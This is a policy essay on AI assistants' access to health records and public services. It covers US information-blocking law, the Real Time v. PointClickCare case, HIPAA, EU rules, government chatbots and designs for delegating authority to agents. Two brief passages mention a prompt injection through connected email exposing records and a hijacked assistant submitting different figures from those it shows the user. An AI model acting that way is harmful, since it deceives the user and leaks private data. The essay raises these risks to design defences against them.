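The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law from 2016, prohibits "information blocking" by healthcare providers, health information networks and vendors of certified record systems. Information blocking is any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless a law requires the practice or a federal exception covers it.

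A vendor breaks the law if it knew, or should have known, that its practice would probably interfere with access to medical records. A provider, such as a hospital or clinic, must also have known that the practice was unreasonable, which is harder to prove. The government can fine a vendor up to $1 million per violation, while a provider may lose some Medicare income instead.

The exceptions decide most disputes. Some protect privacy or prevent physical harm, and these five are the most relevant to software that fetches records.

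| Exception | What a record holder may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Block a connection that endangers records | The block must address a specific risk and apply consistently. |
| Performance | Act against an app that slows the system down | It must treat similar apps alike. |
| Manner | Supply the data in a different way from the one requested | It must be technically unable to do what the requester asked, or unable to agree terms. |
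| Fees | Charge for access | The fee may not depend on the requester's revenue. |
| Infeasibility | Decline certain requests, including most third parties' requests to change a record | It must meet the conditions for that type of request. |

The fees exception rules out royalties that a powerful record holder might otherwise demand. In December 2025 ONC confirmed that a vendor cannot rely on the exception if it requires a revenue-sharing deal for access. But a vendor that supplies data exactly as the requester asked can negotiate a market price without meeting the exception's conditions.

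The infeasibility exception lets a clinic give a patient's agent read-only access to her record. This is a sensible default for a diagnosis or a prescription, where a wrong entry could injure her. It makes less sense for a phone number or an appointment, which many portals already let patients change themselves.

### Real Time v. PointClickCare

The leading case on bots and medical records concerns nursing homes. Real Time Medical Systems looks for small changes in residents' health, such as a change in weight, that may precede an emergency like sepsis. About 1,400 of the 1,700 nursing homes it serves keep their records with the vendor PointClickCare.

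The homes gave logins to Real Time, whose bots downloaded the homes' records. Judge Wynn wrote in *Real Time Medical Systems, Inc. v. PointClickCare Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the opinion of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, that doing this by hand would have taken 450 people working around the clock. PointClickCare's standard contract restricted bots, but the company did not complain to Real Time for about eight years.

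Around 2020 or 2021, PointClickCare began considering a competing product. In November 2022 it introduced CAPTCHAs. Real Time assigned staff to solve them and cut its downloads from four a day to two. During merger talks in 2023, Real Time revealed its methods, customers and finances to PointClickCare. That October, PointClickCare began showing CAPTCHAs that even people could not read, and it locked accounts that failed them. By early November, Real Time had lost access to the records of more than 700 homes.

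PointClickCare's API provided only about 30% of the data Real Time needed. Its standard terms also barred products that PointClickCare judged, at its sole discretion, to compete directly with its own. The companies' engineers had started work on a fuller connection when PointClickCare ended the talks without explanation. Price was probably not the obstacle. PointClickCare normally charged $65 a month per home, and a Real Time executive testified that his company had offered $70, which would come to about $1.2 million a year for 1,400 homes.

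The court upheld a preliminary injunction against PointClickCare on 12 March 2025. PointClickCare conceded that unreadable CAPTCHAs and locked accounts were information blocking unless an exception applied. Judge Wynn held that the company had to prove an exception applied, and rejected all three it relied on.

- Manner: Companies that "cannot reach agreeable terms" must have made a real effort to agree. PointClickCare had simply stopped negotiating.
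- Performance: PointClickCare's only hard evidence against Real Time's bots was two charts from April 2023. Its own software handled 1.2 million automated medication entries a day.
- Security: PointClickCare identified no specific risk. Real Time had no known breaches and held the highest security certification in its field, and PointClickCare could have asked it for a list of its usernames.

The Cures Act does not let companies sue each other for information blocking. Real Time sued for unfair competition under Maryland law and used the federal violation as evidence of unfairness. The American Hospital Association and the Electronic Health Record Association, which represents vendors, argued that only federal officials should enforce the law, because hospitals and vendors need one predictable interpretation of it. Wynn called their concerns genuine but found no sign that Congress intended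 to exclude state claims. Courts in other states could still decide differently.

The decision requires a record vendor to justify blocking medical software, a protection that Perplexity's shopping agent does not have at Amazon. But Real Time was an established company with permission from the homes and ten years of safe use. A vendor could more easily exclude an unknown developer's agent on security grounds, provided it could identify the danger and treated similar agents alike.

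### Does the ban protect AI agents?

In December 2025, ONC stated in guidance that interfering with an automation technology's access to health information "could implicate the information blocking regulations", and gave agentic AI as an example. ONC reasoned that the legal definition does not depend on how someone seeks the information.

The word "could" leaves room for the exceptions, and guidance does not bind a court. Later that month ONC proposed to put the point into the regulations by changing the definitions of "access" and "use" to include autonomous AI systems. It also proposed to:

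- remove the provision that lets record holders refuse most third parties' requests to change records;
- require market rates and ban unconscionable terms in contracts to supply data in the way a requester asked;
- narrow the conditions under which a record holder can call a request infeasible after offering alternatives.

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026 without any of these changes. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) amends the regulations on certified software and on TEFCA, but not those on information blocking. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT* that ONC significantly scaled back its original plan. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had taken its objections seriously and "deferred finalization to allow time for additional consideration".

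ONC postponed the changes but did not reject them. The existing definition still applies, so a vendor that blocks an AI agent still needs an exception. Developers lack a regulation that mentions autonomous AI. Such a regulation would carry more weight in court than guidance and would be harder for a later administration to withdraw. According to the law firm Fenwick, the government plans further interoperability rules from ONC.

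ONC also intends future certification requirements to "move beyond read-only interactions", and it expects developers to combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol. If ONC adopts such requirements, the patient's assistant might be able to reschedule an appointment through the hospital's API. For now, the assistant would have to use the portal in a browser.

A clinic that blocked this browser agent could argue that the API already gives the agent the patient's data without her password. That seems a fair use of the security exception if the API supplies everything she can see in the portal. The clinic's case is much weaker if the API leaves out her doctor's messages or her scanned letters, because the agent then has no other way to get them.

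### Epic's lawsuits and the argument over safety

Vendors argue that easier access attracts companies that lie about why they want records. In January 2026, Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, which runs a TEFCA network, and companies that had obtained records through it. Epic alleges that these companies pretended to be treating patients, obtained nearly 300,000 records and profited from them, including by offering them to lawyers looking for clients. Health Gorilla denied wrongdoing.

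When a hospital asks for an unconscious patient's allergies, another hospital's system usually answers automatically, because the patient could die while someone checks the request. The alleged method exploits these automatic answers. The requester states its own purpose, so a company that falsely claims to provide treatment can collect many records before anyone notices.

Assistants normally use a different type of request, in which the patient proves her identity and asks for her own records. Epic's allegations, if true, are a reason to check treatment requests more strictly, but they provide little evidence that patients' requests are unsafe. A thief with stolen identity documents might pass as a patient, but would have to do this for one person at a time, which makes collecting 300,000 records far harder.

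Data companies reply that vendors use safety concerns to hold back competitors. Particle Health, which retrieves records for other companies, sued Epic in September 2024. Epic had cut off some of Particle's customers earlier that year because it doubted they were treating patients. Particle claims Epic was really protecting its own business of supplying records to insurers. Epic denies this. In September 2025 a judge allowed some of Particle's antitrust claims to proceed.

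Both sides may be partly right, since a vendor can dislike a competitor and still find real abuse among that competitor's customers. In the PointClickCare case, the court looked at when the vendor acted, what evidence it had and whether it had considered milder measures. The same factors would help judge Epic's conduct. An independent body could investigate suspicious members of a network, so that a competitor would not decide whom to cut off.

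### The 2026 HIPAA rule

The information-blocking law limits how record holders may obstruct others. HIPAA separately gives patients a right to a copy of their own records, and the government strengthened that right in November 2026. The new rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's auditor. Hospitals and insurers have 180 days from the effective date, until mid-July, to comply.

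*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) summarises the rule's main changes. Providers and insurers must answer a patient's request for records within 15 days instead of 30, though they can extend the deadline once by 30 days. They must send electronic records to the patient's personal health app for free and publish online what they charge for other kinds of copies.

A FHIR API can return data in seconds, so the 15-day limit matters mostly for material that the API does not supply. The rule's definition of an electronic health record is broad enough to include images and billing data.

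It defines a "personal health application" as one that the consumer directs and that is not managed by a provider, an insurer or one of their contractors. ChatGPT's Health feature appears to fit this definition, because OpenAI runs it for the user and not for a hospital. If it does, the patient could ask her hospital to send an old scan to ChatGPT free of charge, although ChatGPT would still need a way to receive it.

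Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes, the founder of b.well, and Lisa Bari, a health policy specialist, welcomed the rule. They also want simpler identity checks and records that AI can use more easily. Simpler checks would help people who give up halfway through but could also help impostors, so any change needs testing for resistance to fraud as well as convenience.

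### Records outside HIPAA

HIPAA applies to providers, insurers and the companies that handle records on their behalf, but not to an app merely because it holds medical records. It therefore covers a patient's blood test in the hospital's system and in her dermatologist's ChatGPT plugin, but not in her own ChatGPT account. The hospital may warn her about this, but it generally cannot refuse to send the records on the grounds that it objects to the app's privacy practices.

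OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertisements. It also encrypts connected records more heavily than ordinary chats. OpenAI can revise these commitments, whereas a hospital cannot opt out of HIPAA by changing its privacy policy.

Some federal protection remains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about a breach. *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (FTC, 2021) explained that a "breach" includes an app disclosing health information without the user's authorisation, as well as theft by hackers. The FTC has since withdrawn that statement in its *Rescission of Policy Statement*, partly on the ground that a 2024 version of the rule superseded it.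 The rule itself still applies. State laws add further duties, and Washington's allows individuals to sue.

If the patient also connects her email, a prompt injection attack could expose her medical records. OpenAI runs extra checks before ChatGPT shares health information through another plugin, and may ask the user to confirm. By default, ChatGPT can take "low-risk actions" with new Health connections without asking, but users can require it to ask before every action.

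Sharing records can still be worthwhile despite these risks. A patient with a rare disease may gain a great deal from an assistant that can compare ten years of results from five hospitals. She could reduce her exposure by connecting only the hospitals relevant to her question and disconnecting them afterwards.

### Taking records to another assistant

If a patient disconnects a hospital from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced copy of her records within 30 days. Anything from the records that appears in a conversation stays there until she deletes the conversation. OpenAI's instructions don't describe a way to send the synced records directly to Claude or another assistant.

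This matters less than it would for an assistant's memory of her, because the hospital still has the original records. She can connect Claude to the same sources and get a new copy, which may be more up to date than an export from ChatGPT. With TEFCA, she might need only one identity check.

She would lose what she had added since connecting. Suppose she tells ChatGPT that she stopped taking an antihistamine in June and that her mother has asthma. ChatGPT saves both facts in her Health profile but cannot add them to the hospital's record. A new assistant that read that record would still list the antihistamine as a current medicine. The mistake could affect its advice about drug interactions, so she would have to correct the list again or ask her doctor to update the hospital's record.

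A shared format could fix this fairly easily, because FHIR already covers medicines, conditions and family history. An assistant could export a patient's corrections as FHIR data, marked as coming from the patient so that a doctor would not mistake them for clinical findings.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU has chosen a slower and more uniform approach. Its European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, gives patients a right to see their electronic records immediately and free of charge. They will be able to download a copy in a common European format and have it sent to another healthcare provider, including one in a different member state. Makers of record systems will have to support that format before they can sell their products in the EU.

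These rights will apply to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from March 2029, and to test results, scans and hospital discharge reports from March 2031. American patients can already send a blood test to ChatGPT. Europeans may have to wait more than four years for a comparable right under this regulation, though some countries' own portals already offer downloads.

The European right to have a hospital send records directly is also narrower, because it covers transfers to healthcare providers but not to consumer apps. A German patient who wanted an assistant to read her results would have to download the file and upload it herself. The GDPR would still protect the data, since it applies to the assistant's provider as well as the hospital and treats health information as especially sensitive. It would also give her a portability right over the copy she uploaded.

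## Government portals and public services

Some European governments run portals where patients can download their medical records. Governments also collect taxes, pay benefits and issue passports online, and people ask assistants for help with all of these. For example, a patient whose eczema forces her to cut her working hours might ask whether she can claim a benefit.

### Explaining, submitting and proving identity

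An assistant could explain a benefit to a claimant, fill in and submit the claim, or prove the claimant's identity to the benefits office. Each of these gives the assistant's provider more power than the one before.

If the assistant only explains, its provider influences which benefits she hears about. She can still check the answer on the government's website.

If the assistant also submits the claim, its provider sees the claimant's income, savings and illness. The provider could charge for filing or steer her towards a paid product. A wrong figure could lead to a demand for repayment or an accusation of fraud, and the benefits office will normally hold her responsible for what the form contains.

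If an AI assistant's provider also verifies a user's identity for public services, every office depends on that company to confirm who she is, and a suspended account could cut her off from her tax, benefit and health records on the same day. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) came close to such an arrangement in 2021, when it announced that people would need an account with a private company, ID.me, to use its online services. Most would have had to submit a video selfie for facial recognition. After members of Congress objected, the IRS dropped the facial recognition requirement in February 2022.

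People have only one tax office and one benefits office, and cannot change them without moving to another country. If those offices admit only one company's AI assistant, people cannot avoid the restriction by using another office, whereas a shopper whom Amazon turns away can buy from another store.

### Answers without visits

In England, the Department for Education's *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey?* (2026) reports that links to several of its services have appeared more often in AI search while visits to their pages have levelled off or dipped. It gives no figures and does not rule out other causes.

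When the Department for Education loses visits, it loses the chance to tell people about things they did not ask about, whereas a publisher loses advertising income. A teenager leaving school who has never heard of T Levels, an English technical qualification, cannot ask an assistant about them, but a careers website can list them among her options. The department therefore worries more about incomplete answers than wrong ones. A reader of the post suggested that the dip might instead show that people want short answers without being led through several pages, and both explanations could be true.

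The Dutch evidence comes from a survey by the research firm GfK for SIDN, which manages the .nl domain. SIDN's *AI and government websites* reports that more than half of Dutch people were using an AI tool at least once a month by September 2025. People who used AI visited government sites less, especially if they were aged 13 to 24 or used a phone. Total visits to government sites still rose slightly, mainly because of older people using computers. SIDN's written summary does not give the sample size or the size of the drop. The correlation does not show that AI caused the drop, since people who use AI may differ in other ways from people who don't.

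The Australian consultancy IBRS calls the change a boon for local councils, which would gain a sophisticated interface that Google maintains for them. In *Digital Citizen Services*, IBRS expects council websites to keep carrying out the services, while Google may become residents' main way of reaching those services. This would save councils money, but they would have little say if Google changed how it presented their services.

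There are few tests of accuracy, and most are old. In the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team concluded in January 2024 that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. On TaxCalcBench, a 2025 test using simplified American tax returns, the best model calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly.

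Current models would probably do much better on all of these, but their answers still depend on the guidance they read. A charity worker who commented on the department's post had asked an AI tool about eligibility for a new allowance. The answers were confusing because they combined snippets from different sources. She also judged the official guidance to be at a postgraduate reading level.

A test that checks only for errors would also miss omissions, which are the department's main worry. Suppose 1,000 people ask about a benefit and 950 get a correct account of it. If 300 of the 1,000 also qualify for a second benefit that no answer mentions, the assistant still scores 95% even though 300 people miss out on money. The department had not yet tested its own services through AI systems when it published the post, but it expected such tests to become routine.

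### What governments are building

One of Britain's two projects, GOV.UK Chat, answers questions using the 80,000 pages of guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the chatbot's full launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since a quiet release in March. The chatbot filters out personal information and does not try to give advice, so it could tell the patient the rules for a benefit but not whether to claim it.

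The other, more ambitious project is to build an assistant, powered by Claude, that guides people through official processes. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that the government had chosen the company to help build it. The assistant will start with job seekers and remember their circumstances between visits, though they can control what it remembers or opt out. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* describes it as entirely optional, with a pilot due later in 2026.

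Diia.AI, the assistant for Ukraine's government portal and app, Diia, already completes some tasks. It began issuing income certificates on the portal in September 2025. *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) announced an open test version for phones, which can also issue proof of residence. When a driver receives a traffic fine, the assistant notifies her and provides a link to pay it. She might also want to know how to contest the fine, which a ministry has less reason to volunteer than an assistant working only for her.

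Diia.AI uses Google's Gemini model, and the Ukrainian company Kitsoft helped build the rest of the system, according to Lviv IT Cluster's *Diia.AI* (2025). The OECD says the system runs partly on Diia's own servers and partly in Google's cloud, and that data from state registries stays out of the cloud. Keeping the data out protects privacy and should also make Google easier to replace, because the records would not have to move.

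The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. Its chatbot draws on 29,000 government websites and needs no account (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). The General Services Administration runs it, using Gemini and xAI's Grok. The chatbot can guide people through an application but cannot file one (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). According to the site, it will offer forms, applications and renewals by early 2027. An executive order signed at the launch requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*).

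| Assistant | What it does now | Model supplier | Exit terms | Access for rival assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers questions | Not named at launch | None announced | They can read GOV.UK's public pages |
| GOV.UK assistant for job seekers | Pilot planned for 2026 | Anthropic | A goal that the government can maintain it alone | None announced |
| Diia.AI | Issues certificates and helps people pay fines | Google | None announced | None announced |
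| America.gov | Answers questions | Google and xAI | Not public | They can read agencies' public pages |

Governments have disclosed little about how they would leave their suppliers. 鲍 notes in *特朗普推出AI政府门户America.gov*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the White House has not explained its purchasing agreements for America.gov. Britain's goal is the most specific, and Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants to achieve it. But a team that can maintain the software may still be unable to replace Claude. To do so, it would need to store job seekers' saved details itself and regularly test other models on the same tasks.

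Official connectors for outside assistants mostly cover public data. The US Census Bureau and France's open-data portal, data.gouv.fr, have published servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Any compatible assistant can use them to look up a town's population or find a dataset, but not to claim a benefit for someone.

### Giving an agent authority without a password

Government login systems generally forbid people to share their passwords. The rule protects users from thieves and abusive relatives, but it also forbids them to give their login to an AI agent. If someone logs in herself and then lets a browser agent take over, the government office may not be able to tell which of them submitted a claim.

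The risk grows when one login opens many services. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House budget director, promotes the federal login service across government. Agencies have two years to offer it and may keep commercial alternatives (Robles, 2026, *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*). America.gov will also use Login.gov. The executive order includes a promise not to create a central system of records, but *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that a single credential could open records that stay in separate agencies. An agent with that credential could open them too.

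Governments already let people authorise others to act for them or see their records. The Dutch login, DigiD, is strictly personal, but a companion service lets people authorise somebody else to handle a particular matter, such as a tax return, and withdraw the permission later. In the US, a taxpayer can use Form 8821 to give a named person or company access to her tax records for chosen years, but not authority to act for her.

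The EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that holds official credentials, could bring such permissions to phones. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. People can use it to prove one fact at a time, such as being over 18, without revealing their date of birth. The wallet must stay under its owner's sole control, so owners should not hand it to an agent. But under the same law, wallets should also be able to prove that someone has the power to represent another person. Lawmakers had human representatives and companies in mind, but a government could apply the same idea to an assistant's provider.

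In the patient's case, it might work like this.

1. She logs in to the benefits office herself, using her wallet.
2. She names her assistant and chooses what it may do and for how long.
3. The office issues the assistant a token with those limits.
4. The assistant drafts the claim. The office then sends a summary directly to her phone, and she approves or corrects it.
5. The office records what the assistant did and what she approved. She can cancel the token on the same page where she granted it.

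In simplified form, the permission might read:

```json
{"person": "the claimant",
 "agent": "her chosen assistant",
 "may": ["read_claim", "draft_claim"],
 "ask_her_first": ["submit_claim"],
 "may_not": ["change_bank_account"],
 "expires": "2027-03-31"}
```

The summary has to reach her without passing through the assistant. Otherwise, an assistant that had misread her payslip, or that an attacker had hijacked, could show her one figure and submit another. If she later changed assistants, she would cancel this token and issue a new one, without having to prove her identity to a private company.

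### South Korea and ActiveX

South Korean rules meant to make online banking safe tied citizens to one company's product without naming the company.

In the 1990s, US export controls limited browsers sold abroad to encryption too weak for banking. South Korea's information security agency therefore developed its own cipher, SEED. Browsers did not support it, so banks and public offices gave people an add-on to install. On Internet Explorer, the add-on used ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let a web page install and run a program on the user's PC.

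A 1999 law also gave special legal status to digital certificates from approved issuers. A certificate was a file on the user's computer that worked as an identity card and signature. Regulators then required one for online banking, and later for card purchases of 300,000 won (about $300) or more. The software that handled certificates relied on ActiveX as well.

The US relaxed its export controls in 2000, which removed the original reason for a separate system, but the Korean rules remained. Netscape was disappearing by then, so developers had little reason to support anything except Internet Explorer. People with a Mac or Firefox could not use many bank and government websites, and nearly everyone used Internet Explorer. Kim Keechang, a law professor, sued a certificate issuer in 2007 for not supporting other browsers, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2009.

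The system made people less safe in one respect, because it taught Koreans to approve ActiveX programs whenever a site prompted them. These programs could do almost anything on a PC, so attackers could exploit the habit. When Microsoft tightened the limits on ActiveX in Windows Vista, many sites stopped working and officials advised people to delay upgrading.

Starting in 2009, smartphones put pressure on the rules because iPhones could not run ActiveX. In 2014 President Park Geun-hye complained that foreign fans of a Korean television drama could not buy the heroine's coat online. Regulators dropped the certificate requirement for card purchases that year and for banking in 2015. The certificates lost their special status in December 2020, 21 years after the original law. By then, many sites had replaced ActiveX with other programs that people still had to install.

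The rules required a specific method when they could have required a result, such as reliable proof that the customer had approved a payment. A government could repeat the mistake by requiring agents to use a security feature found only on certain phones, or a connector format that only one provider supports. If the rule expired unless officials renewed it, they would have to check whether the reason for it still held.

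### Free File and Direct File

American tax filing shows what can happen when a government leaves a service to private companies and promises not to compete with them. In 2002 a group of tax software companies agreed with the IRS to offer free online filing to most taxpayers, eventually the 70% with the lowest incomes, and the IRS promised not to offer its own tax software.

The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that 104 million people were eligible for the programme, called Free File, in 2019, but only about 2.5 million (2.4%) filed through it. More than 14 million others who qualified may have paid for tax software.

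The companies that offered Free File also sold paid products, so they had reason to keep the free service obscure. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had added code to its Free File page to keep search engines from listing it. People who searched for free filing could easily end up in a different TurboTax product that charged them partway through. Intuit later agreed to pay $141 million to about 4.4 million customers, or about $32 each, without admitting wrongdoing.

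At the end of 2019 the IRS banned companies from hiding their Free File pages and withdrew its promise not to compete with them. H&R Block left the programme in 2020 and Intuit in 2021. The IRS then built Direct File, a free website for simple returns. It accepted about 141,000 returns from 12 states in 2024 and 297,000 from 25 states in 2025. Users rated it highly, but the Trump administration closed it before the 2026 season, citing low use and high costs.

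The IRS's Direct File handled only about 0.2% of individual returns, but it was just two years old and excluded many people who had complicated income or lived in states it didn't cover. Opponents argued that a tax collector has a conflict of interest when it helps people work out what they owe. That is a fair concern about any state-run assistant, though tax software companies had a conflict too. The IRS published much of Direct File's code in 2025, so others can inspect and reuse the tax logic.

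The order on America.gov covers services with more than 100,000 users a year but exempts IRS tax filing, according to Bureaucracy Times. An assistant's provider could therefore become the new intermediary for tax returns. If the assistant listed only paid tax software, or listed it first, people could again miss free filing, even if no one hid the page for it.

### A state-run assistant, open APIs or one supplier

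A state-run assistant needs no advertising and can connect directly to official records. Voters and courts can hold the government responsible for the assistant's mistakes. But the government controls what the assistant tells people. At its launch, the America.gov chatbot contradicted President Trump by stating that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, and it soon stopped answering some political questions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers while others got refusals. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports speculation that the administration interfered, but also that the chatbot continued to contradict other claims by Trump.

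A public-service chatbot can reasonably avoid politics. The episode matters because a government could just as quietly stop its assistant from mentioning a benefit it wanted fewer people to claim. If people could ask other assistants too, they would be more likely to notice the omission.

Open APIs would let the patient use any assistant that met published standards, and keep the same access if she switched. British tax software works similarly. The tax authority, HMRC, requires many businesses and self-employed people to file through software, and any developer that meets its technical terms can connect. The taxpayer approves the software through her HMRC login, and the permission lasts up to 18 months. But HMRC doesn't make this software, so people depend on private companies to keep offering free versions, much as Americans did under Free File.

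Requiring certification could shut out small developers, as in banking. An assistant that only reads a person's records needs less scrutiny than one that files claims, so a government could set a lighter test for it. The government would also have to forbid providers of certified assistants from selling users' benefit records or using them to choose advertisements. Otherwise, the provider of a free assistant might profit from information that the law required users to give the state.

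A contract with one supplier is the quickest of these policies to carry out, since officials have only one system to test and one company to hold to account. But it transfers the switching cost from the user to the state, which may have to pay more at renewal. Cheap introductory offers are already common. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies a year of their assistants for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. Those deals were for government staff, but if staff build services around one model, it becomes more expensive to replace.

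A government could combine these policies by building open APIs, running a basic assistant on them and hiring a company to supply the model. That assistant would use the same APIs as everyone else's, so officials would soon notice if the APIs were inadequate. The contract should let the government change models and should never repeat the IRS's promise not to compete. The combination would cost more at first than a single contract, and a small country might reasonably begin with public guidance and a few common forms.

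### Keeping a route without an assistant

Some people cannot use an assistant, and others will not want to give one their records. Anyone may need another way to reach public services if an assistant fails or its provider closes their account. A reader of the GOV.UK Chat announcement asked what someone without a smartphone should do, and GDS replied that the information remains on the website. EU law on digital identity goes further by forbidding services to disadvantage people who do not use a digital wallet, and a similar rule could cover assistants.

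A legal right to use older routes may not be enough to keep them open, because they cost more per user as people leave them. Suppose a phone line costs £10 million a year to run, mostly for staff and equipment it needs however many people call. With a million calls, each costs £10. If assistants take nine-tenths of the calls and the line's budget stays the same, each remaining call costs £100, and closing the line starts to look sensible, even though the remaining callers may be the ones who need it most. Vought already describes phone, in-person and paper contact as "more costly and often less secure", and the OECD entry on Diia.AI describes the assistant as the intended single access point for all services on Ukraine's portal.

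Forms could also become too hard to complete unaided. If nearly everyone has an agent to answer 200 questions, officials have less reason to cut them to 20. A government could regularly test whether people can complete each important form without an assistant, and simplify it if too many fail. It would also need to give people who claim by phone or on paper the same deadlines and right of appeal as people who use an agent.
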